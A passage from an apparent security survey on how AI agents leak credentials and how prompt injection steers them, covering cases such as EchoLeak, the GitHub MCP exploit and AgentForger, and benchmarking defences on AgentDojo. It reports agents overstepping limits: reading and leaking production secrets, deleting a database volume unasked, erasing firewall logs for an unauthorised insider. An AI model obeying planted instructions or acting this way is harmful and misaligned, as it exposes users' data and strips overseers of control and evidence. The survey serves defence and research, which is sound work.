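About 7% of the infected computers had an Anthropic token on them, and about 70% had a Google one. A thief with both could open the victim's Gmail without going through Claude. The Claude session is most useful to the thief when the victim never signs in to the connected platform on the infected computer, or when that platform's session has expired.

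Okta's conclusion that most of the infected machines held AI-related session tokens is true only if every Google login counts as AI-related, since Google uses a single sign-on for all its services. Okta calls a token "unexpired" if the date on it had not passed, but providers may have cancelled some of these tokens, and Okta doesn't report trying them. The firmer finding is that 24 API keys for AI services still worked. OpenAI is missing from the table because it mostly issues encrypted tokens. Okta found 2,937 of these, most of them from OpenAI, and points out that a thief can present one without being able to read it. Nothing connects this batch to the accounts in Anthropic's warning, although the warning came out only four weeks earlier.

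### Leaks with no attacker

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes an AI coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review and instead read all of the computer's variables (presumably its environment variables). Over ten sessions it repeatedly read entire configuration files, exposing live production passwords and tokens for a personnel system, although nobody had attacked it. A model's description of its own behaviour is weak evidence, so logs of what the assistant read and sent would be better evidence than the "confession" that the coverage emphasises.

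Udinmwen blames a lack of institutional memory, saying that agents ignore past warnings. A model starts each session with only the text the software gives it, so a correction made in one session doesn't carry over to the next unless someone saves it where the agent will load it.

Docker, which makes software for packaging and running programs, explains that an agent that has to connect a program to an outside service will open the project's configuration file to find the key's name. The key itself is on the same line, so the agent reads both and sends the key to the model's provider with the rest of the context.

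The developer Kevin Roleke put realistic fake secrets into six software projects, asked coding agents to look around each project and help set it up, and logged everything they sent to Anthropic or OpenAI. Every agent sent at least one secret from every project on every run. The request practically invited the agents to read configuration files, so the result is weak evidence of how often other tasks expose keys. But it suggests that developers who keep live keys in a project should expect a setup task to send some of them to the model's provider.

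Credentials in a prompt can leak through the AI service that receives them. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises a test of this by the industrial security company Dragos. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing unique web addresses and decoy credentials that raise an alarm when somebody uses them. Outsiders opened the addresses and used the Amazon cloud credentials. Dragos reports evidence of compromised providers and of unauthorised access to prompts by companies that sell model capacity through marketplaces. The summary gives no rate for any provider, so it can't show that a prompt sent straight to a major developer is at much risk. The risk is greater for a company whose requests pass through a cheap reseller.

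Developers can also publish credentials by accident. Claude Code asks the developer before it runs certain commands, and offers the option "Yes, and don't ask again". Choosing it saves the approved command to a settings file, including any password or key the developer typed in it. If the developer later publishes the project with that file, anyone can read the password or key. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public GitHub projects, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026).

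The breakdown of that total is less clear. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) counts 1,122 secrets in the local settings file and 1,160 more in shared settings, saved agent conversations and project histories. That leaves 257 unaccounted for, and The Hacker News instead describes 1,122 as the number of copies of the file. Because project histories preserve old versions of files, a leaked password can still be found there after the settings file is deleted, and only replacing the password makes the old copy harmless.

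Developers also paste live keys into their agents' instruction files. In two-thirds of the projects where Radware's *The New .env* found a credential in such a file, the credential appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation. Often, the developers had kept the rest of their documentation free of credentials and made an exception so that the agent would work. The credentials included production database passwords and payment service keys.

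GitGuardian, a company that scans code for secrets, counted about 28.65 million new secrets on public GitHub in 2025, up 34% in a year, according to Docker. AI-assisted code leaked secrets at roughly twice the general rate. The agents may not have caused the difference. People who use them may be less experienced or may be building programs that need more keys, and a person usually approves the code before it becomes public.

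### What makes a loss worse

How long a credential stays valid matters because thieves often find it long after it leaks. Most of the readable web tokens in Okta's batch were valid for between a few minutes and an hour, so they would have expired by the time anyone downloaded them. A plain API key could easily still work. Short-lived tokens help less when the thief also takes the refresh token, as happened at Salesloft.

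Old keys also tend to grant more access than anyone remembers. GitGuardian describes an agent that deleted a database volume, without being told to delete anything, using an API key with far more power than its task required. According to GitGuardian, a human developer who found an unrelated, all-powerful key in a six-month-old file would probably leave it alone, but an agent trying to fix a problem may use it.

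When several agents share a key, a theft from any one of them exposes everything the key opens. Sharing also slows the response, because the platform's logs show the same identity for every agent and the owner can't easily tell which one lost the key. Cancelling the key stops all the agents at once, so a company that would quickly cut off one misbehaving agent may hesitate to cancel a key its billing depends on. Organisation-wide secrets in GitHub Actions carry this risk, since a job in one poorly secured project can expose a key that many projects use.

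Agents that staff build inside customer databases and project trackers often run on an employee's own credentials, according to *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026). The agent's actions then look the same as the employee's, and the agent may stop working when the employee leaves, which gives the company a reason to keep the employee's account open.

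Changing a password, which is many people's first response to a theft, may not be enough to stop the thief. OAuth separates an application's access from the user's password, so a grant of access can survive a password change. The Drift thief used tokens, so Salesforce customers could not have relied on a password reset to stop the theft. Google's advice to those customers listed resetting passwords and cancelling the tokens as separate steps.

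Some platforms end sessions early when a password changes. In Microsoft's sign-in system, a password change or reset is one of five events that make participating services end a session before it expires, according to an Everywan blog post on Microsoft's documentation. An infected computer is not one of the five. It triggers a cutoff only if Microsoft's risk detection flags something and rates the user as high risk.

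Tokens can also keep working after a user signs out. A Claude user who writes as cyborghound reports that tokens Claude had already issued still worked after a command to log out of all sessions, and cites an entry in Anthropic's public issue tracker describing tokens that were still valid after three or four days. This is one user's account, and the cited entry may not reflect how Claude works now, but it is a reason to check that access has ended.

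Even a complete sign-out leaves the malware in place. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* points out that malware on an infected computer can steal the new session too. The user has to remove the malware before signing in again on that computer, and should change passwords from a different, clean device.

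## What a compromised agent can reach in connected systems

Connecting an agent to several platforms creates more risk than the sum of the separate connections, because the agent can move data from one platform to another. Through the office assistant, a stranger's email can reach the customer database even if the administrators of both platforms do their jobs well. An administrator who manages only one of the platforms can't see the whole route.

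### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into fetching private data and sending it out. If any one is missing, this kind of theft fails. An agent that reads strangers' mail and private files but can't send anything out may still give its user a false summary, but it can't leak the files.

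Willison's essay lists 14 products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q, in which the problem appeared between April 2023 and February 2025, and three more from the weeks before he wrote it. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. Those fixes left the model as likely as before to follow planted instructions.

That repair works when one company controls the whole product, but MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources, so no single vendor controls the combination. Willison concludes that vendors can do nothing to protect people who mix tools themselves. This is a little too strong, since the host application handles every tool call and could refuse some combinations. But the host would have to know which tools return text written by strangers and which can send data out, which isn't always obvious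 even to the tools' developers.

### Counting the routes

In the office assistant described earlier, mail and the code host bring in untrusted text, all four platforms hold private data, and mail and the code host can send data out. A route for theft needs one of each. With $U$ sources of untrusted text, $P$ private stores and $E$ outward channels, the number of routes is

$$U \times P \times E = 2 \times 4 \times 2 = 16$$

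A stranger's public issue on the code host can lead the assistant to look up customer records and email them to an outsider. An email can also lead it to copy private code into a public post.

If the company instead gave the employee four assistants, each connected to one platform and unable to pass anything to the others, only the mail and code host assistants would have a route. Each would have one, because its platform offers all three ingredients. The file store and customer database assistants would have none. The other 14 routes exist only because one assistant connects all four platforms, and eight of them lead to the file store or the customer database.

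The number of routes a new connection adds depends on what the assistant is already connected to. A staff records system that admits no outside text and sends nothing out would raise the count from 16 to 20. A chat service that admits outside guests would have all three ingredients, and would raise the count from 16 to 45 (3 × 5 × 3). An administrator who approves connections one at a time could easily underestimate how many routes each one adds.

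The count measures exposure, not probability. Sixteen routes do not make a theft sixteen times as likely as one route would, because they all depend on the same model following planted text, and an attacker needs only one to work. The count also gives a folder of lunch menus the same weight as the customer database. It is more useful for comparing two designs of the same system, such as before and after a company separates the assistant's permissions. Because the count is the product of three ingredients, removing one entirely brings it to zero, which is much more effective than trimming all three.

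The inputs are easy to undercount. If outsiders can share documents into the file store, the assistant has three sources of untrusted text and 24 routes. Outward channels are even easier to miss. Willison points out that a tool can pass data to an attacker by requesting a web address, loading an image or showing the user a link to click.

Two cases from 2026 show how data can leak through features that few people would have considered a risk. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents send email to the user's own inbox without approval, and Willison explains that images in those messages could leak data to an attacker when the messages were displayed. Researchers also used Claude's tool for fetching web pages to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links it found in the pages it fetched.

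### What crossed in three demonstrations

Microsoft 365 Copilot can draw on a user's mailbox, OneDrive files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats to answer questions. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single email from a stranger could make Copilot leak whatever was in its context, including material from OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Microsoft already had a classifier to catch injected instructions and a filter on outgoing links. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack chained together ways around these and other defences.

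Copilot's permissions worked as designed. As the Aim Labs researchers explain in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, they limit each user to files that person may already see, but those files can be highly sensitive. The outside attacker needed only the employee's existing access.

Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, because the victim did not have to click anything. Copilot retrieves mail when it looks for material relevant to a question, so the victim presumably still had to ask it something.

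Microsoft rated the flaw critical and finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that the default settings left most organisations open to the attack until then, and that neither Microsoft nor Aim found evidence that anyone had used it against a customer.

The security company Zenity demonstrated a similar attack on ChatGPT at the Black Hat hacker conference in August 2025. The victim had connected ChatGPT to Google Drive, and the attacker shared a document containing instructions hidden from human readers. When the victim asked for something ordinary, such as a meeting summary, ChatGPT instead searched the Drive for API keys and sent them to an outside server. The victim did not have to open the document, according to The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a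 Google Doc made ChatGPT access data*.

Zenity's attack could extract only small amounts of data, not whole documents. However, an API key is short enough to steal this way and can give access to a much larger store of data. OpenAI quickly blocked the specific method, although The Decoder notes that the underlying approach remained technically possible. OODA Loop's *A single poisoned document could leak secret data via ChatGPT* makes clear that the stolen keys came from a Drive account set up for the demonstration, so there was no real victim.

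In the third case, private data became public within one platform. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) describes an agent connected to a GitHub account with one public repository (a project's store of code and documents) and several private ones. Anyone could file an issue on the public repository. The researchers filed one containing instructions, then asked the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, to look at the repository's open issues. The agent read the private repositories and put what it found in a public pull request, including the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

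The owner was fictional, and Invariant Labs reports no real victims. The application, Claude Desktop, asked the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that confirmation protects users only if they study the details of every action, which becomes a burden when there are many.

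Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not fix this alone, because its server had no faulty code to patch. The server had used the owner's token to return an issue and private files and to open a pull request. Invariant recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that its own product enforces. The rule would have stopped the leak, but it would also stop developers from using the agent to copy a fix from one project to another.

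GitHub changed its server in two stages. In August 2025, GitHub began scanning what agents send to public repositories and blocking any credentials it detects (GitHub, 2025). This would catch a leaked API key but not other private information, such as someone's salary. In December, GitHub began removing invisible text from issues and pull requests before a model reads them (GitHub, 2025), but this doesn't remove malicious instructions written in visible text.

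The December release also added an optional "lockdown mode", which hides text in public repositories if the person who wrote it lacks permission to change the code. This addresses the demonstrated attack, since the stranger who filed the issue would have no such permission. DevClass had called an earlier proposal of this kind crude because it would also hide useful contributions, and public issues exist largely to collect bug reports from strangers. According to the security company Aikido, faulty permission checks in versions up to 1.0.2 could let malicious users bypass the mode, and version 1.0.3 fixed them.

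None of the three demonstrations has a known victim, but similar ones keep appearing. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that each broke AI agents in a different way within ten days in July 2026. The next month, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools to attack agents through indirect prompt injection.

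### Altered records, payments and messages

Willison's three conditions apply to stealing data. An attacker who wants to change data needs only two things, untrusted text that the agent reads and a tool that makes changes. If the office assistant could write to all four platforms, its two sources of untrusted text would give 2 × 4 = 8 routes for tampering, none of which are included in the count of 16. For example, a stranger's email could prompt the assistant to change a customer's delivery address without any private data leaving the company.

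*Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, from the security company Trend Micro, uses the term "return-to-tool" for the general pattern in which planted text makes an agent use its approved tools against the person it serves. Its example involves agents connected to databases through a vulnerable MCP server. People had downloaded the server's packaged version more than 100,000 times, but that count includes tests and repeat installations, so it is a poor measure of how many working databases were at risk.

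The fullest account of how a compromised agent could reach payments is a hypothetical procurement scenario that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published in May 2026. In it, an organisation gives an agent broad access to avoid delays and reviews those permissions only at installation. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output without checking it. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's full authority to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

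The three weaknesses in this story reinforce one another. Broad permissions let the attacker do more, a single review at installation means nobody notices that those permissions have become excessive, and the other agents' trust spreads the damage beyond the agent that was attacked. A company that assessed the minor tool by its own permissions would have rated it as safe. The scenario is plausible because it requires no unusual flaw, but the agencies offer it as an illustration and do not report that it happened.

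Researchers have shown several of the same effects on a real product. In July 2026 Zenity disclosed AgentForger, a flaw in OpenAI's ChatGPT Workspace Agents, which companies use to build agents for their staff. If an employee clicked a malicious ChatGPT link, the service created a new agent that obeyed the attacker. The agent could use every platform the employee had already connected, and it did not have to ask for approval.

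In Zenity's tests, described in The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, the agent mapped the company's people and projects and found a board presentation that mentioned planned layoffs. It also found a database password in the company's Slack messages. Then, acting as the employee, it sent colleagues Teams messages directing them to a fake sign-in page. In another test, it requested approval for a wire transfer of $242,500. No money moved, but the request would have been more convincing than one from an unknown address because it came from a colleague's real account.

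OpenAI fixed the flaw on 8 June 2026, four days after Zenity reported it, by removing the link feature that made the attack possible. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) describes about a dozen tests, all run by the company itself, and names no victims. Zenity sells security for agents, and its talk of a "forged insider" is partly marketing. But its underlying point is sound, because approval prompts are supposed to limit what a misdirected agent can do, and here the attacker's instructions could switch them off.

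### Spread to other agents

In one test, Zenity used the agent to send more malicious links inside the company, which compromised more agents. Each new infection needed another employee to click, so the spread would have depended on how many people trusted a message from a colleague.

Where agents work together, an attack may not need a person. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker who compromises one agent can affect another that fully trusts it. In another of their scenarios, a customer support agent uses a scheduling component from an outside supplier, and the system checks permissions only at startup. Because the system does not check again, an attacker who takes over that component can use sensitive account functions, then move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

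The office assistant could spread an injection in a simpler way. If it saved a summary of a malicious email in the file store, a colleague's assistant might later read the summary as an internal document. The file would carry the employee's name even though the instructions came from a stranger, so any rule that trusts text from a colleague's account would let the instructions through.

### Why the logs look legitimate

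A platform's log typically records who made a request, when, and what they asked for. When planted text steers an agent, all of that looks normal. The agent presents its own valid token, generally connects from its usual servers, and requests something it has permission to do. In the customer database's log, a lookup prompted by a stranger's email looks the same as one the employee asked for, perhaps down to the customer's name.

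The log lacks the text that led the model to make the call. That text was in the model's context, which the software around the model may not have saved. An investigator would have to match the database's entry to a conversation, find everything the model had read by then, and judge which passage it was following. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that agents' records are often huge and repetitive, and may be scattered across several agents. Rerunning the request may not help, since an agent can act differently on an identical prompt.

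In the procurement scenario, the agencies expect these legitimate-looking logs to delay detection. Fraudulent approvals are also hard to detect automatically, because monitoring tools flag departures from normal behaviour and procurement agents normally approve payments. An unusual amount or a new supplier might still trigger an alert, but a modest payment to a familiar supplier whose bank details have changed probably would not, unless somebody also watches for those changes.

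An agent with enough access can also destroy the evidence. The agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and can write almost anywhere on a company's computers. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it does both, although the insider has no authority to delete logs. The agencies recommend that agents have no permission to write to logs, and that a person approve any request to delete them.

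How far to trust a statement that an attack had no victims depends on what the company making it could check. Microsoft ran the servers behind Copilot and knew what EchoLeak looked like, so there is some reason to trust its finding that no customers were affected. A company that checked only its own database logs and found nothing unusual would have much weaker evidence.

### A steered agent compared with a stolen token

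A thief with the assistant's token reaches the same platforms by a different path. The table compares the two for a typical case.

| | Steered agent | Stolen token |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Often one session, longer if the instructions reach memory or a schedule | Until the token expires or somebody cancels it |
| Speed | One round of tool calls at a time, through the model | As fast as the platform answers |
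| Visibility | The usual identity and the usual servers | The usual identity, but perhaps an unfamiliar address |
| Remaining limits | The token's scope, the agent's tools, approvals, filters and the model's training | The token's scope and the platform's own rules |

Stolen credentials are better suited than prompt injection to taking data in bulk, as the Salesloft Drift theft showed. Data stolen through prompt injection generally has to pass through the model's context, which limited both EchoLeak and the Google Drive demonstration. However, Aim Labs warned that an attacker could have Copilot pick out the most sensitive material in its context, whereas a thief with a bulk export still has to search it.

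Agents can also act quickly. The Decoder mentions an OpenAI model that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a performance test and took more than 17,000 actions there. The incident gives an idea of how much an agent can do without checks on each step, although nobody had planted instructions in this one.

When an injection reaches an agent's memory or schedule, it is less clear that stolen credentials would give an attacker longer access. In the ZombieAgent attack, Radware's researchers planted entries in ChatGPT's long-term memory so that the attack persisted, according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*. The data left directly from ChatGPT's servers, and the user's computer showed no sign of a breach. The agent that AgentForger created ran every five minutes without further action by the employee. Neither attacker held a token, and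 changing the user's password would not obviously have stopped either attack.

The larger difference is that a thief can bypass any protection in the software between the model and the platform. For example, GitHub's lockdown mode and its scan for credentials in tool calls are features of its MCP server, so neither would apply to someone who used a stolen token with GitHub's regular API.

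## How far training and filters make models resist injection

Developers try to stop an injection before it leads to a harmful tool call, either by training the model to ignore planted instructions or by adding software that cleans or inspects what the model reads. Both methods work much better than they did in 2024, but it is less clear how well they work against an attacker who studies the defence and keeps trying.

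### How researchers measure resistance

Many researchers test defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates four settings: banking, travel booking, the chat service Slack, and a general office workspace. According to Yu and colleagues, these contain 97 ordinary tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or emailing a manager. Each test pairs a task with a goal that an attacker might have, such as sending money to a stranger's account, and plants an instruction for that goal in data the agent will fetch during the task. There are about 950 such pairings. AgentDojo's code then checks which tools the agent called and, where possible, what changed in the simulated accounts.

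The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. An agent that does nothing would score a perfect 0%, so researchers also count how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that restricts an agent to tools chosen in advance. With Alibaba's model Qwen3-Max, no attack got past the filter, but the agent completed only 6% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86% without the filter.

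A low attack success rate can also mean that the model is too weak to do what the attacker wants. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, in only two of the four settings. In the other two, the model often failed at the attacker's goal even when it was given that goal as the user's request.

Test results can depend more on the choice of attack than on the choice of defence. He et al. tried four standard attacks on an undefended agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The weakest worked 0.2% of the time and the strongest 33%. They suspect that recent models saw the best-known attack wordings during training. A defence tested only on those wordings would look excellent even if it stopped few other attacks.

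All four were fixed attacks, which keep the same wording whatever defence they face. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and usually improves the attack by trial and error. In January 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, reported that new attacks developed by its testers succeeded 81% of the time in its agent-hijacking test, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks defeated most of the twelve published defences they tested.

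Adaptive tests are harsher than most real attacks. In the version He and colleagues use, the simulated attacker knows how the defence works, knows the user's task, and can watch how the agent responds to each attempt. A stranger writing to the office assistant would rarely have all three advantages. Fixed tests are too easy, because the simulated attacker never changes its approach.

### Why the number of attempts matters

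If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$P(k) = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ chance of succeeding at least once. If a better defence cuts the rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to about 10%, and the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to get back to 63%.

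Measured results follow this curve only at first. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The success rate rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100, while the formula predicts 38% and 99%.

The likely reason is that 4.7% is an average over situations that differ in difficulty. If attacks succeed 1% of the time in each of 100 situations, 100 attempts at each will break about 63 of them. The average is also 1% if attacks always succeed in one situation and never in the other 99, but then repeated attempts break only that one. Real agents are somewhere in between. For a given average, uneven difficulty always lowers the share of situations that repeated attempts break, because $1-(1-p)^k$, the chance that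 at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, flattens as the success rate per attempt, $p$, rises.

The formula is therefore an upper bound for an attacker who repeats attempts without improving them. An attacker who learns from each failure can exceed it, because $p$ then rises with each attempt. In either case, a success rate means little unless the number of attempts is also reported.

### Training the model to rank its instructions

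In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to give the developer's instructions the highest priority, then the user's, then text from tools. They created conversations in which lower-ranked instructions conflict with higher-ranked ones, and trained the model to respond as if the conflicting instructions were absent. In other conversations the instructions are compatible, so the model doesn't learn to ignore all lower-ranked instructions. For tool results, they trained the model to ignore any instruction.

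Wallace and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5. The model became much more resistant, even to kinds of attack that were missing from the training data, and its general abilities barely suffered. However, it refused some harmless requests.

SecAlign, which Chen and colleagues developed, trains by comparison. Each example contains a legitimate request, some data with a planted instruction, and two responses. One response does what the user asked and the other obeys the planted instruction. For the office assistant, the better response would answer the customer about the late order, and the worse one would forward the customer list. The training method, direct preference optimisation, minimises this quantity:

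$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the input with the planted instruction, $y_+$ is the better response and $y_-$ the worse one. $\pi$ is the probability the model in training assigns to a response, and $\pi_0$ is the probability the original model assigned to it. $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the original. $L$ falls when the model favours the better response over the worse one by a wider margin than the original model did.

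He and colleagues tested the released SecAlign models on AgentDojo. On Llama 3 8B, SecAlign cut the success rates of two attacks from 11% and 17% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 35% to 24%. Meta SecAlign, a later version for the larger Llama 3.3 70B, cut the rates for the same two attacks from 22% and 19% to 0.8%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 60% to 78%. The untrained model had often made small formatting errors in its tool calls, such as leaving out a closing brace, and the training happened to correct them. The same improvement is unlikely in a model that already formats its calls properly.

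Training adds no extra step when the agent runs, so it doesn't slow the agent down. The work comes beforehand, and Yu and colleagues point out that developers must repeat it whenever they update the underlying model. Most companies that rent a model have to rely on the vendor to do this training. The resulting resistance is still only a learned tendency, and Ye and colleagues' finding that a passage's style can outweigh its label suggests one way it can fail.

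### Marking and cleaning untrusted text

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2024, changes untrusted text so the model can recognise it more easily. The simplest version puts delimiters around the text and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. Stronger versions insert a marker throughout the text or encode all of it.

Three teams have tested delimiters on AgentDojo, with poor results. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, He and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 18% with delimiters and 17% without them. On gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, Yu and colleagues found that delimiters reduced the success rate of the strongest attack from 26% to 23%. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, attack success rose from 33% to 49% when delimiters were added. Hines and colleagues had earlier reported a fall from above 50%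 to below 2%. The difference may be partly due to the stronger versions of the defense they tested, and is probably also partly due to newer attacks. Delimiters do have the advantage of adding little delay, about a second per task in He and colleagues' tests.

Repeating the user's request after each tool result is just as simple and works rather better. For gpt-oss-120b, it reduced the strongest attack's success rate from 26% to 15% and raised the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 62% to 69%. Yu and colleagues still consider attack success rates above 10% unusable in practice.

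They propose a more thorough approach, tool result parsing, which passes on only the data the agent needs:

1. When the agent decides to call a tool, the software asks a model what data the call should return, what format the data should have, and what limits the values should satisfy.
2. The tool runs, and a model extracts the values that meet this description.
3. The agent receives those values and never sees the rest of the result.

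If the agent needs a customer's email address, for example, the database might also return a phone number, a description and several comments. Only the email address reaches the agent, so it won't receive any instructions in the comments.

This doesn't work when the user wants a summary of a whole email. For long text, Yu and colleagues add a second check, in which the software shows the text to a model and monitors whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the software either rejects the text or has a model remove the part that prompted the call.

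With both steps in place, the strongest of the three fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.5% of the time, compared with 22% to 30% on undefended agents. But the agents became much less useful. With Alibaba's qwen3-32b, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 84% to 45%, or to 37% if the check came before the parsing. Much of the loss came from the check, which often mistook normal data for a trigger and deleted something the agent needed. With parsing alone and the full conversation for context, the same model completed 72% of its tasks, but more attacks got through. The defense also requires extra model calls for every tool result.

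Parsing doesn't catch false values that have the right format. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a doctor, and planted text might give the attacker's address as the doctor's. The software has nothing to remove because the address is correctly formatted, and the agent uses the tool the user intended. He et al. note that such attacks are generally harder to stop because restricting the agent's tools doesn't help.

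### Detecting an injection by its wording

A classifier is a small model trained on examples of injections. It scores each tool result, and the software withholds results that score above a threshold. Classifiers are quick, and in He and colleagues' tests, agents with any of three classifiers finished slightly sooner than undefended agents, partly because they had less text to process.

The problem with these filters is their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested a widely used classifier based on the language model DeBERTa. It interfered with 61% to 65% of harmless tasks, and between 10% and 18% of attacks still succeeded. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through. If the classifier blocked an assistant's access to email during most tasks, the employee using it would soon switch the classifier off.

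PromptArmor instructs a general-purpose language model to find and delete planted instructions. It worked better than most of the specially trained classifiers that He and colleagues tested. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, fixed attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on average, and the agent completed 54% of ordinary tasks instead of 58%. Each task took about 21 seconds instead of 11. He and colleagues interpret PromptArmor's performance as further evidence that ordinary models have already seen the standard attacks. The detector is itself a language model reading untrusted text, and Marco Buono showed how to defeat this kind of defense in 2022.

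### Testing what caused a tool call

AttriGuard, a defence by He and colleagues, tests whether the agent would still make a tool call if the text it had read were less able to direct it, rather than trying to recognise an injection.

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and the software holds it.
2. A model rewrites the earlier tool results so that they read less like instructions. It turns structured data into plain sentences and rewrites commands as third-person reports of what the text says.
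3. The software runs the agent again from the same point, with the same user request and the same past actions but with the rewritten results.
4. If the agent proposes the same call, the call goes ahead. If it proposes a similar call with different details, another model judges whether the original fits the user's request. If the call has disappeared, the software blocks it and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

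In the office example, the agent should still look up the late order in the second run, because the employee asked for an answer about it, but it should no longer query other customers' records, because that request came only from the stranger's email. The agent still uses the original text for its real work, so a poor rewrite doesn't corrupt the reply to the customer.

AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo across four models. The agents remained about as useful overall, but each task took about three times as long (32 seconds instead of 11 on Gemini 2.5 Flash). CaMeL, a stricter design that plans the agent's actions before reading untrusted text, also stopped every attack but took 165 seconds per task.

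Long tasks are harder for AttriGuard because every legitimate call has to pass its test. If the software wrongly blocked 2% of calls, a job with 18 calls would have a 30% chance of at least one mistake, by the same repetition formula. Some of the travel tasks need 18 calls, and Llama 3.3 70B completed roughly 20% fewer of the travel tasks with AttriGuard when there was no attack.

He and colleagues also left 62 pairings out of the benchmark because AttriGuard is not designed to cover them. Some of these attacks succeed through the agent's written answer, without a tool call. In others, the user tells the agent to follow whatever instructions are in a file, such as a to-do list that a stranger can edit. Office workers delegate like this fairly often, so the exclusion matters more in practice than you would expect from the number.

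Zhang and colleagues' AgentSentry uses a similar test but repairs the agent's context afterwards. Each time a tool returns data, the software saves the agent's state and simulates its next step four times, without affecting any real platform. Each run pairs either the user's request or a neutral substitute with either the original tool result or a cleaned copy. If changing only the tool result makes the planned action disappear, the original result probably caused that action. The software also compares results over several steps to catch instructions that take effect later. The agent then receives the cleaned text and chooses its action again.

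None of 949 fixed attacks succeeded against AgentSentry on any of the three models Zhang and colleagues tested. It interfered with only 2% to 5% of harmless tasks, and the agents completed 76% of their tasks under attack on average. The repair is a large part of why they could still finish their tasks. In the office setting, a version that stopped the agent instead also blocked every attack, but it completed 55% of tasks, compared with 92% for the full system. The main drawback is the extra computing the rehearsals require.

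Zhang and colleagues calculate that zero successes in 949 attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.39%. AgentDojo also has 949 pairings, so each pairing seems to have faced only one of the three attack styles they used, and trying all three on each might have produced a success.

They also tested AttriGuard and got worse results than He and colleagues reported. Between 1.5% and 7.3% of attacks succeeded, and AttriGuard interfered with 21% to 26% of harmless tasks. The two teams used different models, which may explain some of the gap. Because AttriGuard lets the agent carry on after a blocked call, task completion fell by only one to nine percentage points. Each team found that no attacks succeeded against its own defence, so independent tests deserve more weight when choosing between the two.

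### The same defences against adaptive attacks

He and colleagues chose 61 AgentDojo pairings at random and gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each. The table shows their results for Llama 3.3 70B and the cost of each defence.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 60% | 14 s |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 56% | 37% | 12 s |
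| PromptArmor (model that deletes instructions) | 0% | 41% | 57% | 18 s |
| Meta SecAlign (training) | 2% | 25% | 78% | – |
| AttriGuard (second run) | 0% | 10% | 54% | 41 s |

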